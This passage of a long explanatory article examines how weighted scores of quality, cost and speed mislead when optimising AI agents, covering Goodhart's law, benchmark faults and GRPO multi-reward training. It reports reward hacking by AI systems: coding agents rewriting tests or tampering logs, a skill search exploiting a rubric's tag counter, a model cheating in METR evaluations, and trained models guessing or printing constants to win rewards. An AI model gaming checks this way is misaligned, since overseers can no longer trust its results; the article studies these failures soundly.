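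A more flexible score lets the value of speed depend on quality. The lecture notes give the form g(q) + h(q)·v(s), where q is quality, v(s) is the value of speed s, and h(q) is the weight on speed at that quality. The score is additive if h is constant. If h is zero for wrong answers, speed counts only for right ones, as with a gate. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* also treats the additive form as a special case of more general ones.

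Additive independence alone does not justify fixed weights, because an additive score may apply a curve to each component before adding them. With equal weights on the square roots of quality and cheapness, C scores 0.67 and A and B score 0.5 each. A user who values the first improvements in quality most could have this preference. The first premise therefore requires preferences to be linear as well as independent, and the linearity rules out C.

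### The evidence from multi-task learning

The largest set of experiments on how much the geometric limit matters in practice comes from multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once. The usual method minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' errors. Researchers have also designed optimisers that rebalance the tasks during training, and have often reported better results with them.

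*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these optimisers with a plain, unweighted sum on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. With standard techniques to reduce overfitting and stabilise training, no specialised optimiser consistently beat the sum. On a dataset with 40 tasks, one of them took about 35 times as long as the sum. On 50 robot tasks, the sum took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised optimisers took more than a week.

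Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the weights. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the training examples. The specialised optimisers only found points on the front that could already be reached with these fixed weights. With French and Romanian, a fixed weighting of about 0.3 and 0.7 was better on both languages than anything the specialised optimisers found. Making the network deeper also improved both languages, for about the same slowdown as a specialised optimiser. Xin and colleagues point out that when every task's error is a convex function of the parameters, some weighted sum reaches each point on the front, so no method can do better. Neural networks do not meet that condition, and the researchers left open whether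 this creates points that weighted sums miss.

Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums can miss some trade-offs even in networks with only two linear layers. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any weights will find that solution. If it is narrower, the tasks compete. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution may lie in a valley where the surfaces meet. For a shared layer of width one, weighted sums reach the whole front essentially only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. If the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that this is possible falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

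In their experiment, a network of width one predicted the forces in three joints of a robot arm. The researchers tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and the solutions clustered at the corners and edges of the front, where one or two predictions were good and the rest poor. A specialised optimiser called MGDA found a balanced solution in the middle. Xin and colleagues also tested MGDA, but in their translation models it found no solutions that fixed weights had missed. The difference therefore seems to come more from the problem than from the optimiser.

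Spare capacity may explain some of the disagreement. In Kurin and colleagues' test with 40 tasks, the plain sum quickly brought every task's training error close to its minimum, so the tasks hardly competed. Spare capacity cannot explain the translation results, where the languages did compete and fixed weights still traced the front. Hu and colleagues do not dispute those results and call for a new theory to account for them. Their proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layer has a width of either one or one less than the number of tasks.

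These experiments offer less reassurance about trade-offs between quality, cost and speed. A larger network can improve at two languages at once, but an agent that reasons for longer nearly always costs more and takes more time. The choice is also often among a handful of agents rather than along a smooth curve, and small sets easily leave dents, as in the robotics comparison and SICA's run.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

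Newer papers do not dispute the geometric result, but they disagree about how much it matters, much as earlier work did. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that well-chosen fixed weights match or beat more complex optimisers in practice, and treats finding those weights with little computation as the main open problem. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) expects dents when language models train on several rewards, because the training uses random attempts, which make the relation between a model's parameters and its results highly non-linear.

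Replacing the sum with Chebyshev scalarisation does not always solve the problem. In small test environments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that learning with either rule left large gaps in the front, even with eleven sets of weights. A method that kept a set of undominated options instead of a single score found most of the solutions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed Chebyshev rule works better than a weighted sum when the front has dents, but still performs poorly when the front is also broken into separate pieces. Chebyshev's guarantee applies only to the rule's true optimum, which a learning algorithm may not find.

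The comparison closest to SICA comes from Yu and colleagues, who used 30 tasks from a secure-coding benchmark. Harnesses found by a weighted-sum search wrote code that was both functional and secure in 70.0% of cases. When a Chebyshev rule replaced the weighted sum and nothing else changed, the figure was 76.7%. The difference is two tasks, measured on the same tasks that guided the search. The gap in security alone was wider, at 73.3% for the weighted sum and 93.3% for the Chebyshev rule.

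Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to how a Chebyshev rule directs the search. It rewards progress only on the component with the largest weighted shortfall, whereas a weighted sum rewards whichever improvement is easiest to find. They also observe that better harnesses often improved functionality and security together, which left little trade-off for a weighted sum to miss, so dents in the front do not seem to be the cause.

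## When the measured components are only proxies

A weighted sum can miss good trade-offs even when its components are accurate. The case for using one also assumes that they are accurate, meaning that they measure what the user cares about and omit nothing important. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) separates the problem of weights from the problem of measurement. The true quality of a solution is a list of values, such as its correctness, novelty and cost, which a scalarisation combines into one number. Since nobody can compute the true values, a system optimises an evaluator's scores instead, and the discrepancy between those scores and the true values is the proxy-quality gap. Changing the weights can reduce the influence of a bad measurement but cannot correct it.

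### What each component leaves out

Benchmark accuracy counts the repairs that pass a set of tests. It doesn't measure maintainability, which is how easily another programmer can understand and change the code. An agent that copies forty lines into three files can pass the same tests as one that writes a single shared function, but somebody who finds a mistake in those lines months later has to correct all three copies.

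Token cost is what the provider charges for the text a model reads and writes, and it excludes the reviewer's time. In the robotics comparison, an attempt by Opus cost $0.47. If a developer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing the patch, the review costs $10, about 21 times as much. A change to the agent that saves 10 cents in tokens but adds a minute to each review raises the score, yet costs the team a net 90 cents per review.

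Run time stops when the agent submits its answer, so it leaves out the delay that a wrong answer causes. Suppose one agent takes 2 minutes and is right half the time, while another takes 6 minutes and is right 70% of the time. Checking each answer takes someone 30 minutes, and after a failure the agent tries again with the same chance of success. The expected time to a correct answer is then 32/0.5 = 64 minutes with the faster agent and 36/0.7, or about 51 minutes, with the slower one.

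Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this kind of loss as compression. A score maps many different behaviours to the same number, as when a flawed checker gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same reward. They hypothesise that strong optimisation pushes a model towards whichever behaviour earns the number with the least effort. In the examples above, that behaviour is duplicating code or answering hastily.

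### Noise in the winning score

An imperfect measure can still be a useful guide, and Goodhart's law describes what happens when people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Random error alone can cause regressional Goodhart, even when no candidate cheats and the tests contain no mistakes. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, choosing the candidate with the highest measurement also selects for favourable noise. Suppose a search produces 15 candidates, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own random sample of 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the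 mean, so the winner scores about 62% on average, which is about 12 points above its true success rate.

Most searches, including SICA's, test every candidate on the same questions, which usually reduces the overstatement. An easy or hard sample then raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't affect which candidate wins, though luck that differs between candidates still can. Suppose every candidate has a 90% chance of solving each question in the same half of the test and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. The part of the error that differs between candidates is then √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 points, and selection overstates the winner by about 7 points instead of 12. If every candidate always solved the same 25 questions and no others, all 15 would tie and selection would cause no overstatement.

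Testing all the candidates on the same questions doesn't remove the error they share. In the same example, the choice of questions still shifts all their scores together, with a standard error of 5.7 points. A search that uses its earlier results can also fit later candidates to those questions.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest of the four to beat, by using Bayes' theorem. These views are compatible. Suppose true success rates vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. By Bayes' theorem, the expected true lead is then 25/(25 + 50), or a third, of any measured lead, so a candidate that scores 12 points above average is probably about 4 points better than average. This corrects the estimate but doesn't change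 the candidates' order when all the scores are equally noisy. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* prefers to reserve Goodhart's name for failures that go beyond this irreducible error, but grants that the size of the error may surprise people.

The distribution of the error matters as well as its size. With normal errors, a higher measurement still means a higher expected true value, though the expected true value rises by less than the measurement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. In the law's weak form, optimising the measure further does not advance the goal, and in its strong form it harms the goal. A bug in the test software that gives one candidate in a thousand full marks is a discrepancy with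 a long tail. It will probably not affect a search over ten candidates. In a search over ten thousand, about ten would get full marks because of the bug, and one of them would almost certainly win.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far developers optimise it. They treat the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default, because a real discrepancy between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This is a judgement about likelihood that does not follow from the theorems alone. But the turning point is hard to find in small projects too, because the score keeps rising after it.

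### Extremes, causes and adversaries

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which the measure was correlated with the goal. For example, the cheaper early versions of a coding agent may also be the better ones, because they no longer reread whole files or repeat failed edits. A team could conclude that low cost is a sign of quality. But once that waste is gone, the agent can only get cheaper by reading less of the code it must understand, so cheaper versions become worse.

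Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of this. One is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. The other is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. SICA's cost term changes regime at $10, because spending beyond that no longer lowers the score. *Embedded Agency* warns that such changes are harder to anticipate than regressional error because they can be sharp.

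Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes a measure that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose a team finds that its agent succeeds more often on runs of under two minutes than on runs of over four, probably because harder problems cause both longer runs and more failures. If the team cuts the time limit to two minutes, the runs get shorter but the problems stay as hard, and the agent now fails on those it would have solved in five minutes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may score longer answers higher, and optimising that reward produces longer answers that are no better.

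Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the measure as a causal failure, as when a teacher changes the grades and nobody learns anything. If the person or system under evaluation does this to earn a reward, the failure is adversarial. Their example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, a story they treat as doubtful history. A coding agent could similarly rewrite the tests that measure its quality.

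*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested models that were not powerful enough for adversarial failures to be expected, and warned that its findings might not hold for models powerful enough to produce them. Wang and colleagues now list rewritten tests and tampered logs among the typical exploits of coding agents.

A search over instructions can game a score without any training. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed and evolved a library of skills, or reusable instructions, for it. On one task, writing sections of analyst reports, the search produced skills that exploited a tag counter in the scoring rubric. The loop could not detect the problem from its own score, but a stronger language model outside the loop did, by comparing the new reports with those from before the search. After the researchers added one check to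 the metric, a judge that took the task into account preferred the new reports in 77% of the pairs it decided.

The same experiments also show proxies working well. Zhang and colleagues built metrics from many small checks for defects and tied them to only ten reference examples. On Python code, database queries and reports, searches using these metrics achieved between 88% and 110% of the improvement that the same search achieved with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards tying the metric to the references, it ended up detecting nothing. A proxy can therefore be adequate for a search of this size if something outside the search checks it.

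### When a proxy cannot mislead

Reinforcement-learning theory offers a strict test of whether a proxy can mislead at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

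where J₁ is the expected true reward and J₂ the expected proxy reward. Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never do harm.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Weighting the rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above a clean kitchen alone. Roughly, an omission is safe only if the omitted things together matter no more than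 any single thing that remains.

That condition is very hard to meet when components vary continuously, because the score then responds to differences of a cent or a second, and any omitted attribute that matters at all outweighs some of those differences. The main theorem makes a similar point about policies. It assumes a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set, roughly meaning that small changes in every direction are available. The last assumption holds when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities. Within such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

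The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies with equal reward therefore lie on parallel flat surfaces, like the points on the sliding line in the previous section. If the proxy's surfaces are not parallel to those of the true reward, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum does not rule this out, because that set also contains an open set, which leaves room for such a change.

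The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. This applies to a search that picks from a fixed list of agents, but not to training, which adjusts probabilities continuously. However, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that a given benchmark is one. If a search keeps writing new candidates, there is also no fixed list for which anyone could check this in advance.

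A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts reversals that no optimiser would plausibly find. For example, solving climate change would earn a dishwashing robot a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do so. They also cite an experiment in which hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that under this definition a proxy is unhackable only if it is the true reward on a different scale. That is broadly right for continuous sets of policies, but not for finite ones. The paper proposes counting a result as hacking only if its true reward falls below a set threshold.

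### What happens to omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an incomplete score can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a score that covers only some of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's true utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so beyond some point one attribute can improve only if another gets worse.

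They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the score. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the higher an attribute already is, the more of that total it takes to raise it further. The table shows one possible path through this example. The starting values are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

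| Stage | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because the measured attributes had been neglected, and then falls well below its starting level. Someone who checked only at the midpoint would conclude that the score worked.

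Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could increase the score by lowering one of them further and using the freed resource to raise a measured attribute. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm, which is that for any chosen level of true utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete score eventually takes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

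SICA's run did not reach the stage that these theorems describe. Its final version had better average quality, cost and time than its first, so it was still removing waste and did not have to sacrifice an omitted attribute such as readable code. The theorems become relevant once further improvement requires such sacrifices, and a team that has seen only good results is least likely to be watching for them at that point.

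The two researchers also show when an incomplete score is temporarily safe. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from raising it divided by the extra resource used. If the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the optimiser wastes nothing, small improvements in the score also improve true utility. In the table, this holds up to the midpoint, where all four sensitivities are equal. This is a reason to include the attributes that currently matter most, even if they are hard to measure, and to review the choice as the system changes.

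Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, of which the employer can measure only some. Their best-known example is teaching, where pay for pupils' test scores may draw effort away from curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, pay is a fixed sum plus a linear bonus, measurement errors are normally distributed, and the worker dislikes risk. For one measurable and one unmeasurable task, the best bonus rate for the measurable one is

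α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error. The C terms describe how the personal cost of effort on one task changes with effort on either. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one.

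If measurement is perfect, the denominator is 1. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each extra unit of measured effort displaces 0.8 units of unmeasured effort. The best bonus rate is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the displacement is one for one, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a flat wage. This assumes the worker would do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, as many teachers would.

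Only part of this applies to a coding agent, which has no salary or dislike of risk, but its tasks still compete. Under SICA's five-minute limit, making code readable leaves less time for passing tests. Language models also tend to write fairly readable code without a specific reward for it, much as teachers encourage curiosity without a bonus. Training that strongly rewards speed and test results may weaken that habit. The economic model therefore implies weaker rewards for what is easy to measure, but a user who normalises three convenient measurements and makes their weights sum to 1 gives all the reward to those measurements.

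### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Software tests are among the best available measures of quality, and SWE-bench Verified, which supplied part of SICA's quality component, was checked more than most. OpenAI released its 500 problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6%) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

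They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that the problem description did not mention. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair failed unless the agent happened to choose that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single mathematical bug, while its tests also covered two others that the original developers had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

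These percentages apply only to problems that o3 often failed. They correspond to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of the 82 were solvable without luck or inside knowledge, an honest agent could score at most about 84%. The best published result had reached 80.9%, so little of the remaining gap to 100% reflected a lack of skill.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, which suggests that those problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled a parameter, listed in a project's release notes, that the tests required but the description did not.

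The faults matter less for comparing versions of one agent than for comparing models. SICA's random sample of 50 problems probably contained about eight faulty ones, but every version faced the same problems, and the solutions the language model had memorised didn't change between versions. Scores of 17% and 53% were also far below the ceiling. The damage grows as scores approach the top, because the remaining points increasingly depend on guessing a name or remembering a solution. Tests that tracked skill well among weak agents therefore track it poorly among strong ones, an effect called extremal Goodhart.

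OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. While some tests rejected good work, others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs could pass. Human reviewers named this second fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark. An optimiser can exploit a test that accepts bad work by doing less, but it gains from a test that rejects good work only if it can guess what the test requires.

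Evaluators must also choose how to score attempts in which a model cheats, and people who use the score may not notice that choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these as successes rewards the cheating. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, and leaving them out may remove the hardest tasks, where cheating is most likely. Any combined score that includes such an estimate also depends on how the evaluator treated cheating.

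### Facebook's points and Bing's bug

In 2018, Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, which it measured with an internal composite score. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the points in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty, whether it was kind or insulting. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to the relationship between the users.

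People who wrote posts adapted to the change. According to the same report, Facebook's researchers recorded in 2019 that a Polish political party had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the party attributed to the new algorithm. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that the company's data scientists had found posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook eventually removed this bad proxy by cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero, but comments written in anger could still earn points.

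*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on more advertisements. Any weighted sum of these two measures with positive weights would have ranked the broken version first.

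Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by breaking queries per user into queries per session multiplied by sessions per user. Good results should lower queries per session, because people find answers sooner, and raise sessions per user, because satisfied people return. If a user goes from 20 sessions of 2 queries each to 18 sessions of 2.5, the total rises from 40 to 45 although the user comes back less often. The researchers therefore recommended sessions per user as a basis for judging changes to the search engine.

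## Valid rewards whose sum trains the wrong behaviour

The figures that misled Facebook and Bing were poor measures of what the companies wanted, but in training, a sum of rewards can go wrong even when a program measures every component correctly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). One problem asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone worked through it in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards used 8 tokens, showed no working and wrongly answered 1.

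Training could produce quick guesses instead of worked solutions for two reasons, and the experiments contain both. The sum may rate quick guesses higher, in which case training worked as intended. Or the sum may rate worked solutions higher, and training may end at guesses anyway. Only the second case contradicts the third premise, that optimising the sum leads to the best available trade-off.

### How GRPO uses a score

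Li and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. Each update has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which may be a weighted sum.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The quotient is the answer's advantage.
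5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

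### Why the easier reward wins

To explain the failure, Li and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between three strategies on a single problem. They call the more important reward primary and the other auxiliary. If the primary reward is for correctness and the auxiliary reward is for brevity, the strategies amount to guessing briefly, working the problem out, and doing something useless, which earns nothing. The table gives the chance of each outcome for the first two strategies.

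| Strategy | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Working it out | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the chance that one answer earns both the correctness and brevity rewards. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that working the problem out gives a correct answer when that answer does not earn both. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, working it out is right 91% of the time and guessing is right 10% of the time. But if each reward has a weight of one half, guessing scores 0.55 on average and working it out scores 0.505, because guessing always earns the brevity reward, while working it out sometimes misses the correctness reward.

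Their first theorem covers any symmetric rule, whose score stays the same when the two rewards are swapped, provided it scores one success higher than none and two successes no lower than one. If η and ρ are both below 1 and each update equals its average value, with no sampling noise, the probability of guessing under GRPO tends to 1 whatever the starting probabilities.

The proof compares guessing with working out the answer. With probability η, both strategies earn both rewards and score the same. Otherwise, guessing always earns one reward, while working out the answer earns one with probability ρ and none the rest of the time. A symmetric rule gives the same score for either reward alone, so guessing never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. Raising one answer's reward while the other answers' rewards stay the same cannot lower its advantage, so guessing has the higher average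 advantage whatever the model currently does. The useless strategy has the lowest average advantage and dies out. After that, every update shifts probability from working out the answer to guessing.

Training can appear to improve the model before guessing takes over. In one calculation, the model starts by working problems out 45% of the time, guessing 5% of the time and using a useless strategy the rest of the time. At first it works out more problems, because doing so earns more reward than the useless strategy and is far more common than guessing. Guessing reaches 99% only after about 10,000 updates. For a user who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the final behaviour is worth 0.19, compared with an achievable 0.83.

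The theorem is consistent with the third premise, because guessing has the highest equal-weight sum. A user who valued the two rewards equally would prefer guessing. Li and colleagues allow for this by calling it hacking only when the true reward is higher for the other strategy. If the true reward is a weighted sum, that happens when ρ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity.

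### Equal weights in the experiments

Most of the experiments used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward was either for brevity or for a negative final answer. Rewarding negative answers imitates a fault in a grading program, since only about 5% of the problems have them. In programming, a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or, in another setting, under 3 milliseconds. Some correct programs met the 60-millisecond limit, but none met the 3-millisecond limit. Each run had 500 training steps. The results below are pass@4, the share of new problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

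| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness alone | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | – |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | – |
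| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | – |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | – |

Equal weights did badly in every row. With the brevity reward, both models shortened their answers to about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. With the 60-millisecond reward, the smaller model's programs ran in 12 milliseconds on average, down from 359. One of these programs printed a constant without reading its input.

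The brevity results need a qualification because these runs capped answers at 512 tokens. The untrained 4B model averaged 497, so the cap probably cut off many of its answers. Its pass@4 was 0.076, so the guessing model's 0.220 was an improvement. In programming, equal weights made both models worse than before training, when their pass@4 was 0.176 and 0.459.

Larger models and another model family gave broadly similar results. With the negative-answer reward, two of Meta's Llama models fell from above 0.92 to about 0.08. On the same reward, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8%. The brevity reward did less damage to these models. The 30B model dropped to nine-token answers early on, but recovered and finished at 57.9%. The larger Llama model learned to reason within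 its limit of 128 tokens and still solved more than half of its problems.

### How division erases a small weight

Giving brevity a smaller weight does not reduce its effect when no answer in the group is correct, because the division in step 4 cancels the weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and a group of eight answers contains two brief ones and no correct ones. The brief answers earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the advantages are 0.075/0.0433 = 1.73 for the brief answers and −0.58 for the others. Two correct answers would have had the same advantages in the earlier example. A brevity weight of 1 or 0.001 would also give these numbers.

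A single correct answer in the group is enough for the small weight on brevity to have its intended effect. If one long correct answer scores 0.9, two brief wrong ones score 0.1 each and the other five score 0, the advantages are 2.62, −0.13 and −0.47 respectively. The model then learns mainly to be correct, and brief wrong answers become slightly less likely. A small weight therefore limits the influence of brevity on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves.

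Early in training, most groups of attempts can contain no correct answer. The untrained 1.7B model solved 14.0% of the new mathematics problems at least once in four attempts, so in eight attempts it could solve at most 28%. At least 72% of groups of eight would therefore contain no correct answer. Only 2.4% of answers were brief, so fewer than one group in five would contain a brief one. But when a group had a brief answer and no correct one, the model could learn only to be brief.

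Li and colleagues used their three-strategy model to calculate how small the auxiliary weight must be when no answer can earn both rewards. The table shows the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which training still ends with the strategy of working problems out. A primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1 give a ratio of 0.11.

| Primary success rate ρ | No division by the spread | GRPO, starting with 85% working it out | GRPO, starting with 60% guessing |
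|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, training settles on whichever strategy has the higher expected sum. With it, the weights matter less than the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, GRPO still trains the right strategy with a larger auxiliary weight than the expected sum would justify, but on hard ones any auxiliary weight may train the wrong strategy. In the calculation for a success rate of 0.2, the model ended up guessing even though the ratio was only 0.001 and it began by working problems out 85% of the time. Training therefore favoured guessing even though working problems out had 200 times the expected reward.

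The calculation treats each problem separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. What it learns on easier problems may therefore carry over to harder ones and offset some of this effect.

The same cancellation occurs at the other extreme. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.1, small enough that an answer that disagrees with the majority can never outscore one that agrees. But the paper shows that when every answer in a group agrees, the coefficient approximately cancels, so the auxiliary term alone produces advantages of ordinary size.

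The problem would be more common with rewards based on cost in dollars and time in seconds than with yes-or-no rewards. Two attempts rarely cost exactly the same, so the rewards in nearly every group without a correct answer would differ, entirely because of cost and time. Suppose a team used SICA's formula as a GRPO reward. In a group of eight failures, seven attempts that each take $2 and 120 seconds score 0.35, and one that stops at once scores 0.50. Stopping at once then has an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and would have the same advantage if the weights on cost and time were a hundred times smaller.

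### Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the experiments

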